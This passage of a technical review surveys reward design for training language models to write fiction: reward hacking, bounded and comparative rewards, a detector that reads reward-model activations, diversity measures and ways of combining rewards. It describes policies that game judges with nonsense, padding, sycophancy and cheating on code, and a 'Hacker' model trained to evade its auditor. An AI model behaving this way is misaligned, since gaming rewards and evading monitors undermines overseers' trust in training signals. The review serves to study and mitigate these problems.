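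Suppose three ordinary stories score 0, 1 and 2 points above the reference, and a piece of ornate nonsense scores 8 points above it. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would calculate.

| Text | Lead over reference | Advantage from raw score | Bounded reward | Advantage from bounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0 | −0.88 | 0.50 | −1.49 |
| Story B | 1 | −0.56 | 0.73 | −0.25 |
| Story C | 2 | −0.24 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
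| Nonsense | 8 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

With raw scores, the nonsense raises the mean so much that training discourages story C. Bounding the scores with a sigmoid function reduces the nonsense's influence, so training encourages story C. But the nonsense still ranks first, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the scores.

In the Gemma experiment, PAR beat the starting model in 70.8% of the length-adjusted comparisons. Two related methods each won fewer than 0.1%. One clipped each score to a band around the running average of recent scores, and the other standardised scores with that average. The running average rises with the policy's scores, so these methods may have kept rewarding further increases, whereas PAR's reference stayed fixed. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without centring it on the reference, also worked much worse than PAR.

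PAR helped less with GRPO. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary rewards, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising. With PAR it ended near 62%, so PAR reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. For Qwen3-4B, the ordinary reward did slightly better than PAR, with 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by stabilising PPO's value model, which GRPO doesn't have.

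GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of bounding the reward. If three stories score 4 points above the reference and a fourth scores 8 points above it, their bounded rewards differ by less than 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives the fourth story an advantage of 1.73, the same as it would get from the raw scores. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, would give it about 0.01, so a developer who wants a bounded reward has a good reason to omit it too.

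Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR hardly raises the best win rate a policy reaches. It mainly keeps the policy near its best for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores. If one of five models overrates gibberish by 5 points and the others score it correctly, the average is only 1 point too high, but averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all five share, such as overrating long stories. Beigi and colleagues found that averaging reward models reduced cheating on the programming tasks from 56.9% to 40.6%, a smaller reduction than Adv-RM achieved. Fu and colleagues tried WARM, which needs less compute because it averages the weights of five reward models into one. It beat the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons after one pass through the data, but its win rate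 fell during a second pass, while PAR's held steady. Training the models on different readers' choices might give them fewer biases in common, but any taste those readers share would still affect every model.

### Changing the criteria during training

In Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), a frozen copy of the starting model serves as the judge. Motwani and colleagues rely on the idea that a model can recognise a better story than it can usually write. When Qwen3 models used pairwise comparisons to pick the best from several stories they had written, GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories.

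Training begins with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. The judge compares every pair in a group of eight stories on that criterion, and each story's reward is its win rate. After 100 steps, training adds a second criterion, plot coherence, and it continues this way until there are 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. With three criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

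The interval between new criteria is based on experiments that trained policies on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point changes the reward before the policy can exploit the old one much further. Keeping the old criteria should stop the policy from forgetting them.

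Three professional annotators preferred stories from the trained 4-billion-parameter model over stories from the same model before training in 70.5% of comparisons. This is stronger evidence than another language model's score, because the annotators would presumably have noticed gibberish or a refusal to write. But they compared the trained model only with its starting point, so their choices don't show whether the changing criteria caused the improvement.

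The team tested this on FictionBench, an independently developed benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each figure is the share of comparisons that the trained policy won against the starting model.

| Reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added over time |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Switching from scores to win rates made a large difference. Adding the criteria gradually helped only with win rates, and the difference was small. A single evaluation covers just 40 pairs of stories, so a gap of four points could easily be chance. Three runs with the criteria in random order had win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, at least as good as the planned order, so going from basic to advanced skills doesn't seem to matter. Randomly leaving out some criteria while training on scores raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%, which gives some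 support to the idea that a changing target helps.

The changing criteria had a clearer effect on variety. With this curriculum, entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choice of words, stayed at 93% of its starting value over the full run. With pairwise rewards but no curriculum, it fell to 83% within 300 steps. Adding a KL penalty to RcRL, however, removed nearly all the improvement in win rate, leaving it at 50.5%.

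Motwani and colleagues report that policies trained with RcRL kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas those trained on a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred. But RcRL optimized against the judge less than the step count suggests. With a batch size of 8 and eight stories per prompt, each step used at most 64 stories, compared with 512 rollouts in *DeepSeek-R1*. According to Lyu and colleagues, fewer rollouts per step also give rare tricks less chance to earn a reward. Motwani and colleagues made only small adjustments to the model's weights, using a method called LoRA, which may also have limited how far the policy could drift.

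The method also takes a lot of compute, since comparing eight stories in every possible pair on 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons for one prompt. Someone also has to write the criteria, and a fixed judge may not be able to tell stories apart once the policy's writing has improved a lot.

### Detecting exploitation during training

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), proposed by Beigi and colleagues, trains a separate detector for exploits. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a text got its score without exploiting the reward model. The Hacker also gets a reward for escaping detection, so each improves in response to the other.

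The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward of an ordinary policy:

$$R = r \times A^{\gamma}$$

The reward is the score multiplied by *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate and γ controls how severely a low *A* reduces the reward. If γ is 2, a padded letter with a score of 9 and an *A* of 0.2 gets 9 × 0.04 = 0.36, while an honest letter with a score of 7 and an *A* of 0.9 gets 7 × 0.81 = 5.67. The formula needs positive scores, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so they would need rescaling first.

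The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the model gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed. The fourth column gives results from using the Hacker's outputs only to retrain the reward model.

| Problem | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward | Retrained reward model | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
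| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Among the methods that try to prevent hacking, ARA also produced the most helpful answers and the most correct programs. The Auditor could distinguish genuine texts from exploits with similarly high scores. Its average estimate was 0.89 for 500 genuine texts and 0.21 for 500 exploits. However, such a classifier helps only with exploits that resemble those it has seen. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting length exploits, and one trained on length exploits was fairly good at detecting sycophancy, but transfer to or from cheating in code was only slightly better than chance.

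None of these tasks involved fiction, where some of the Auditor's training examples could be mislabeled. ARA labels a Hacker text a likely exploit if it scores higher than the text people preferred and produces unusual activations in the reward model. An original story might also meet both conditions. The team checked its genuine examples against task-specific measures of success, which stories lack. ARA also can't correct a bias in the readers' own choices, and it needs access to the reward model's activations, which a commercial judge usually doesn't provide. The Auditor stays fixed while the final policy trains, so the policy could still find an exploit that the Hacker didn't find.

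### Whether comparison itself protects against hacking

Motwani and colleagues argue that relative rewards resist hacking because the texts a story has to beat improve along with the policy. A score out of 10 gives the policy a fixed target it can approach without writing better stories. Their results are the best support for using comparisons. Switching from scores to win rates raised the FictionBench result by 12 points with a fixed rubric and by 18 points with added criteria. Consistent with this, Jia and colleagues' system wrote shorter answers with less self-praise than its scalar counterpart.

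A moving reference doesn't remove the incentive to use a trick. Suppose a judge prefers a story with a self-praising ending to an equally good story without one 60% of the time. If one of eight equally good stories has such an ending, it wins 60% of its comparisons on average. Once seven have it, the eighth wins only 40%, so training still discourages leaving it out. Standard GRPO already has a moving reference, because it subtracts the group's mean from every score.

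Comparison can be worse than scoring at preventing exploitation through length. A judge that always prefers the longer of two stories will reward the longest in the group whether the stories average 500 words or 5,000, whereas a score that has reached its maximum stops rewarding extra length. Fu and colleagues' running averages failed and their fixed reference succeeded, which is also evidence against the idea that a moving target protects the reward. However, their experiment used PPO and a scalar reward model.

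The most direct contrary evidence is that both of Liu and colleagues' policies trained on win rates learned to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Jeong, Tripathi and their colleagues found that showing a judge two texts at once made it more sensitive to style. A policy can exploit that sensitivity no matter what the reference text is.

Some of the benefit credited to comparison may come from reasoning. Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge wrote a critique of both texts, while their scalar model wrote nothing. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, both judges compared texts, but only the policy trained with the reasoning judge avoided the ordinary kind of hacking, and even that judge's verdicts weren't trustworthy.

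Another part may come from the number of verdicts, since a win rate in a group of eight averages seven comparisons, while a score can come from a single reading. Motwani and colleagues' results on health questions suggest that the type of criterion also matters. With the curriculum in place, training on scores improved the model by 13.4%, and training on win rates improved it by 14.6%. They explain that a judge can check directly whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so comparing two answers adds little. Stories have few criteria that can be checked this way, so comparison probably helps more with fiction.

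On this evidence, comparison can give a clearer signal about subjective qualities and keep training useful for longer, but it doesn't protect a reward from a judge's biases. A cleaner test would train separate policies on averaged scores, win rates within the group, and win rates against a fixed text, with the same judge, amount of reasoning, and number of verdicts per story for each. Readers would compare the policies' stories at regular intervals.

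## Creativity, fluency and instruction following as things to reward

A judge that picks the better of two stories assesses several qualities in a single choice, so a rising reward doesn't show which of them has improved. Developers need to define and measure each one to find out, or to reward the qualities separately.

Fluency is grammatical, coherent and readable prose. The most common automatic measure is perplexity. A language model reads the text and estimates how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens,

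$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent. Readability formulas are cruder. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level uses only average sentence length and average syllables per word. The nonsense sentence "Moon the spoon of in blue ran for cup salt" has ten one-syllable words, so its grade level is about 0.1, easy enough for a child starting school. Neither measure is a good test of a long story's coherence, so developers also ask people or language models to rate it.

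Instruction following means meeting the explicit requirements of the prompt. A constraint check tests one requirement. A program can count words or lines, but a judge has to decide whether the tone is melancholy. A poem that meets four requirements out of five scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.8 under proportional scoring. A policy that meets each of the five requirements 90% of the time, independently, averages 0.9 under proportional scoring but meets all five only 59% of the time. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from all-or-nothing scoring if all eight rollouts for a prompt miss the rhyme scheme, because they all score 0. Proportional scoring still rewards the rollouts that meet more of the other requirements, but a policy can score well on it while always skipping the hardest one.

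Psychologists usually define creativity as a combination of novelty and value. A creative story is new and also moves, amuses or interests somebody. Developers turn to learned judges because value has no automatic measure. There are several automatic measures of novelty, which differ in what they compare the story with.

| Novel compared with | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Other texts | How few of its phrases appear in a collection of existing writing |
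| What a reader would expect | Average surprise, −ln *p* per token, under a language model |
| The model's other answers to the prompt | One minus the average similarity between the answers |

These measures can disagree. A policy that always compares time to a pickpocket avoids the more common comparison to a river but shows no variety. Average surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, so rewarding low perplexity penalizes surprise.

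### Three test cases

One invented text is a fluent stock story in which a lighthouse keeper finds a letter that changes his life. Another strings together startling images that never form a story. A third is a fine poem in free verse, but the prompt asked for a sonnet.

| Measure | Stock story | Incoherent story | Fine poem, wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity | high | low | middling |
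| Constraint checks | high | high | low |
| Few phrases shared with other texts | high | high | high |
| Surprise | low | high | middling |
| Distance from the model's other answers | low if they are stock too | high | high |
| Readers' overall preference | often high | usually low | often high |

A story with a stock plot can deserve high scores for fluency and instruction following, but those scores aren't evidence of creativity. Counting the phrases it shares with existing texts can wrongly make it look original, because a writer can tell a worn-out plot in new sentences.

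All three novelty measures wrongly pass the incoherent story because none tests value. Constraint checks that only count words also pass it. Perplexity should catch it, but a language-model judge might not. Heilig found that GPT gave high ratings to near-meaningless sentences.

Only the constraint checks detect that the poem isn't a sonnet, and scoring by proportion may still let it pass. If the prompt asked for a sonnet about winter, under 150 words, that mentions a river, the poem meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75. All-or-nothing scoring gives it 0, the same as a blank page. Whether the poem counts as creative depends on who has to find it valuable. An anthology editor might love it, but a user who needed a sonnet can't use it. Scoring quality and form separately makes the failure visible, though the developer still has to decide how much to penalize a broken requirement.

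### Why a preference reward underpays novelty

Raters seem to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verbalized Sampling* with 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. The researchers checked whether the answer rated more helpful was also more typical, meaning that it had a higher average log probability under a base model, a language model that has only been pretrained.

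The fitted weight on typicality was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical than the other answer multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. If two answers differed by that much in typicality but were otherwise equal, the more typical one would get the higher rating about 59% of the time.

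The effect is clear, but the data don't establish that it is a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in how well they are written, and the more probable one may be clearer. Since perplexity also measures fluency, some of the 0.57 could reflect a reasonable preference for fluent prose. The raters also scored answers one at a time, and the dataset isn't a collection of stories.

Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a preference does to training. They write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

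$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}$$

Training with a KL penalty of strength β against the base model has a known ideal solution, in which each text's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(*r*/β). Substituting the reward above gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates existing differences. Suppose a base model writes three equally good openings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

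| γ | Opening A | Opening B | Opening C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bonus) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

The measured weights apply to the average log probability per token, but this formula uses the total for the whole text, so the weights must first be divided by the number of tokens. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 becomes about 0.003, which gives a γ of 1.07 when β is 0.04 and 3.9 when β is 0.001. These are rough illustrations because GRPO rescales its rewards, but they suggest that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the KL penalty.

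Maximising average reward provides no incentive to keep second-best ideas, even if raters have no preference for the familiar. Suppose three endings are equally probable at the start and have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The ideal policy writes the first ending 58% of the time with a β of 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time with a β of 0.01, although readers would barely notice the difference in quality.

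### Where the variety goes

Zhang and colleagues measured variety at each stage of training Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They compared poems written for the same prompt using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and defined variety as one minus the average similarity. The base model scored 45.4%. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers cut this to 20.8%, and then direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, cut it further to 10.8%.

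So about 70% of the total loss came before any preference training, and raters' preferences can't directly explain that part. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work on other models in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the biggest drop differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the target they should match.

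Clichés can also come directly from training examples. Google's Gemma models often name characters "Elara", and several other models often use "Elias". According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent stories about Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A preference reward didn't create this pattern, though it might reinforce patterns like it.

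Much of the variety seems to remain in the trained model. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, prompts the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. Averaged over several models, it raised the variety of stories from 22.2% to 34.7%, while asking for a plain list of five stories, without probabilities, raised it to 29.6%. Human raters noticed less of a change. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of stories an average of 2.74 with ordinary prompts, 2.76 with plain lists and 3.06 with probabilities.

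### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

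Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, which makes it hard to tell from these figures how many different ideas the models produced. They reanalysed some of the original answers and found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do converge, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

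In the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, 90.2% compared time to a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer metaphors. The answers are heavily concentrated, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of it.

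In their experiment with prompts, asking models to write as a poet known for startling images nearly tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread. But the effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance. A policy rewarded for embedding distance might likewise earn that reward largely by varying its wording rather than its ideas.

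Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 independent human judgements per example and found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. Rewards would therefore be least reliable when a policy can choose between several good but different stories, which is when variety matters most.

### Rewarding variety directly

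*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds variety to a pairwise reward. The policy generates eight answers, which the algorithm randomly splits into four pairs. A judge compares each pair in both orders. If its two verdicts conflict, the algorithm treats the pair as a tie and leaves it out of the update.

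With a base reward of 1, each loser gets −1 and each winner gets the length of the shortest winner in the group divided by its own length, so the shortest winner earns 1 and one twice as long earns 0.5. The algorithm also splits the eight answers into subgroups, averages the embeddings in each, and measures how far each answer is from its subgroup's average. It rescales these distances so that the closest answer gets a bonus of 0 and the furthest gets 1. It then multiplies the bonus by a weight λ, adds it to the reward, and uses GRPO's usual formula to turn the totals into advantages.

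Suppose two pairs tie and four stories remain, all in one subgroup, with λ set to 1.

| Story | Verdict | Words | Comparison reward | Variety bonus | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | won | 400 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.79 |
| B | won | 800 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| C | lost | 500 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.39 |
| D | lost | 600 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.50 |

Story B overtakes the shorter winner because it is the most unusual. Story D lost its comparison, but training discourages it much less than it does story C. With these settings, no loser's total can exceed a winner's, however unusual the loser is.

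The algorithm switches off the bonus when the answers in a subgroup are all nearly the same distance from their average. This is meant to withhold the bonus from groups of similar answers, but four completely different stories can also be equally far from their average, and they would lose the bonus too.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on role-play, in which the model answers questions in character. The table gives their results for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Language models scored the first two qualities from 0 to 5, and the last column is the number of groups of answers with similar meanings.

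| Training | In-character style | General answer quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Scores, GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| Comparison only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Comparison and variety | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Scores and variety | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

Comparison alone didn't preserve variety and left slightly fewer clusters than ordinary scores did. Adding the bonus restored some variety but lowered general answer quality, and the model was still less varied than before training. Combining the bonus with ordinary scores raised variety far above its starting level but weakened the in-character style. The researchers attribute this to the bonus dominating the training.

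The paper claims about 30% more clusters than GRPO. The gains for its three models were 15%, 26% and 47%, and in its plot for different values of λ, the gain exceeds 30% only when λ is above 0.8.

The published examples raise another doubt. The GRPO model gives three short, nearly identical answers when asked, in the role of an emperor, which behaviour is immoral. The new method's answers differ more, but they are over ten times as long, and one repeats a whole sentence. The length rule only compares winners within a group, so it doesn't discourage a policy from making all its answers longer together, and stories could grow even longer than these answers.

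Other methods introduce variety at a different point in training. DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), rewards diversity and quality together. On competition mathematics, it beat GRPO on single attempts by 3.51 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.90 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. With 128 attempts per problem, where one correct answer is enough, the gains were 7.62 and 10.16 points. Variety helps there because a program can identify the correct attempt. A writer has no such program for choosing among 128 drafts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to fiction.

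Ismayilzada and colleagues' creative preference optimization (2025) builds creativity into the preferences used for training. Zhang and colleagues describe it as covering several facets of creativity. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead ties variety to explicit mode tokens, which are labels that specify the kind of answer the policy should give.

### A reward model for stories

Developers can also try to make the judge itself reward creative writing. *Rewarding Creativity*, published in January 2026, trains a generative reward model to compare two continuations of a story. The judge receives the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what comes next, analyses both continuations and picks one.

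Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs without giving reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote reasons for each pair in both orders. As Jia and colleagues did with Claude, the team kept only the pairs on which Gemini agreed with the human label both times. This left about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, whereas random guessing would have left a quarter. The team fine-tuned the judge on these examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the other screenwriter-labelled pairs and on further pairs where several language models agreed in both orders. However, an appendix describes the labels as mainly the work of language models, so it is unclear how much of the training data humans labelled.

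During this second stage, the algorithm gave confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts a weight of 1.5, hesitant mistakes a weight of 1, and confident correct verdicts a weight of 0.5.

The largest judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of the 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the judge's lead is probably real. The team then used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model, comparing each rollout with a randomly chosen one, as Jia and colleagues do. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the model's stories to Gemini's in 59.1% of comparisons and Gemini's in 25.4%. The model also won 62.7% of comparisons against a policy trained in the same way with a Bradley–Terry reward.

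These are good results for overall story quality. However, the paper describes the 68% as agreement with "human creativity judgments", when the screenwriters chose the better story rather than the more creative one. Their stated reasons included coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact. The paper lists originality among the things its judge analyses, but the four general criteria in the prompt used to label the machine-judged pairs are fidelity to the outline, consistent characters, logical flow and pacing. The labelling model adds criteria for each task, which might include originality but don't have to.

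The fluent stock story would do well on all four, while a continuation that abandoned the outline for a better idea would fail the first. Keeping only the pairs on which several models agree may further favor stock stories, because it removes the stories that divide judges, which probably include unusual ones. The researchers also planned to collect human ratings of creativity on a scale from 1 to 12, but they report only which stories people preferred overall. The experiment therefore can't show whether the trained model became more original or just better at telling the story in the outline.

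## Combining several rewards into one

A developer may measure creativity, fluency and instruction following separately, but GRPO needs a single reward for each rollout. A program can combine the separate rewards arithmetically, for example by adding them. Alternatively, one judge can weigh a list of written criteria against one another and give a single verdict. With arithmetic, the developer can see and change how much each quality counts. A judge can give a missed rhyme almost no weight in one poem and decisive weight in another, but nobody can look up those weights.

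Suppose a prompt sets a 150-word limit and the policy writes three drafts. A judge gives each draft a preference reward from 0 to 1, and a constraint check gives 1 if the draft keeps to the limit and 0 if not. The table shows the combined rewards under two sets of weights and under a gate, a rule that gives no reward to a draft that fails the check.

| Draft | Preference | Check | Sum, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Gate |
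|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | **0.72** | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | **0.72** | 0.68 | **0.6** |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.4 |

The weights determine how many points of preference passing the check is worth. With weights of 0.7 on preference and 0.3 on the check, passing is worth 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 points, which is more than A's lead of 0.3 over B, so B wins. With 0.8 and 0.2, passing is worth 0.25 points, which is less than A's lead, so A wins. The gate puts A last under either set of weights.

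GRPO computes quite different advantages from these totals. With the first set of weights, draft A gets −0.23 and draft C gets −1.09, so training discourages C, which is dull but kept to the limit, more than A, which is good but broke it. With the second set, A gets 0.93, so training encourages it even though it broke the limit. With the gate, A gets −1.34, so training discourages it.

A gate that sets the reward of failing drafts to 0 works only if the preference rewards are positive. Bradley–Terry scores are defined only up to an added constant, so every draft for some prompt might score below 0, and the failing drafts would then rank above the passing ones. Summing the rewards avoids this problem under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and the constant cancels.

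### Rewards on different scales

Rewards that vary more widely within the group have more influence on a sum. Here a Bradley–Terry reward ranges from 2 to 8, while the check can only be 0 or 1.

| Story | Preference | Check | Raw sum | Advantage from raw sum | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
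| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

The raw sum gives both rewards a weight of 1, yet it ranks the stories in the same order as preference alone. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate the total in this way, even if the developer meant the others to count.

The last column shows the total when each reward is normalised before adding, by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. The check now counts as much as preference, and story 2 comes first. But normalising magnifies noise, as it does with a single reward. The check's influence also depends on how many stories pass. In a group of eight, passing rather than failing adds 2 points to a story's advantage when four stories pass, and about 3 when seven pass.

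*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalises each reward in this way, adds the results, and then normalises the sum across all the prompts in a batch. The last step stops the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and training sometimes failed without it.

The GDPO paper mainly argues that GRPO loses information when it combines rewards. For example, if two rollouts can each earn two yes-or-no rewards and the first earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. GDPO doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 when the second earns both. The paper also claims that GDPO can give different advantages to three rollouts that each earn one of the two rewards. With equal weights it can't, because the advantages from one reward cancel those from the other.

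This loss matters less for stories, because a judge's graded scores will rarely add up to identical totals. A difference in spread between the rewards is a more likely problem.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, and it beat GRPO on all three. It raised accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 6.3% for one small model and 2.3% for another. On writing, however, GDPO scored lower than GRPO when Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared them in *MatrixReward*. On WritingBench, GDPO scored 61.57 against GRPO's 61.98 with Qwen3-8B, and 48.11 against 49.44 with Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the GDPO judge scored each criterion separately while the GRPO judge gave one overall score.

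Even with normalised rewards, the policy may not follow the developer's priorities. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than another, the policy often pursues the easy goal whatever the weights. They got better results by rewarding the easy goal only once the reward for the hard one had reached a threshold. For a story, this could mean giving no credit for the right length until the writing is good enough. However, a threshold on a Bradley–Terry score would mean something different for each prompt, because each prompt's scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant.

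### Length, quality and format

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combined three rewards to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write texts of up to several thousand words.

For the length reward, another language model predicts a suitable range from the prompt, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Text within the range scores 1. Shorter text scores its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words score 0.5, and the score also falls gradually above the range. The writing reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on human preferences. The format reward checks that the policy produces one block of planning followed by one answer. It also penalises repetition, because a policy can easily reach a target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

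The team normalises each reward within its group and averages the three resulting advantages. This is meant to keep length or format from overwhelming quality, but the team reports no comparison with a sum of the raw rewards.

The trained model scored 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 8.55 for DeepSeek-R1, but it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 in literature and art (8.4 to 8.6). The three rewards explain only part of the overall score, because Wu and colleagues also trained the model on 30 billion tokens of books, articles and reports before applying the rewards, and had it plan before writing. With neither addition, the same rewards produced a score of 8.04.

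Qwen2.5-72B was the judge on Arena-Write, the team's own benchmark, and the team had also built its writing reward from that model. The policy may therefore have learned preferences that the judge and the reward model share. Human readers also tended to prefer the policy's texts to those of DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen3 model, which is better evidence that the texts were good.

### Pushing rule-breaking drafts below average

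In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep training from encouraging well-written drafts that break a rule, which equal weights would sometimes have done. In their example, a user asks for an advertising slogan that starts with X and has at most 15 words. The writing reward model gives 8.9 to a slogan that meets both requirements and 9.0 to one that has 16 words and starts with the wrong letter.

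Their writing reward is a Bradley–Terry model trained on 200,000 labelled pairs. For the constraint check, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model turns the prompt into a checklist and verifies each item, and a text passes only if it meets all of them. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty δ from every text that fails, and recalculates the penalty for each group:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum r}{n - k}$$

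Here *n* is the number of rollouts, *k* is the number that fail, and *r*_max is the highest reward among those that fail. The penalty is just large enough to put the best failing rollout γ points below the group's mean after the penalty.

Suppose three texts have rewards of 8, 8 and 3, only the second fails, and γ is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19)/2 = 4. The rewards become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, and the advantages are 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93.

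So every failing text gets a negative advantage, but it doesn't necessarily come last. In this example, training pushes twice as hard against the weak text that passed as against the good text that failed. The same can happen with the three drafts in the opening example. With a γ of 0.05, draft A drops from 0.9 to 0.425 but stays above draft C. With a γ of 0.1, it drops to 0.35 and comes last.

The table shows the results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. WriteEval is the team's own set of Chinese writing tasks, scored by how often the model's text beat a strong reference answer. ComplexBench and IFEval test instruction following.

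| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
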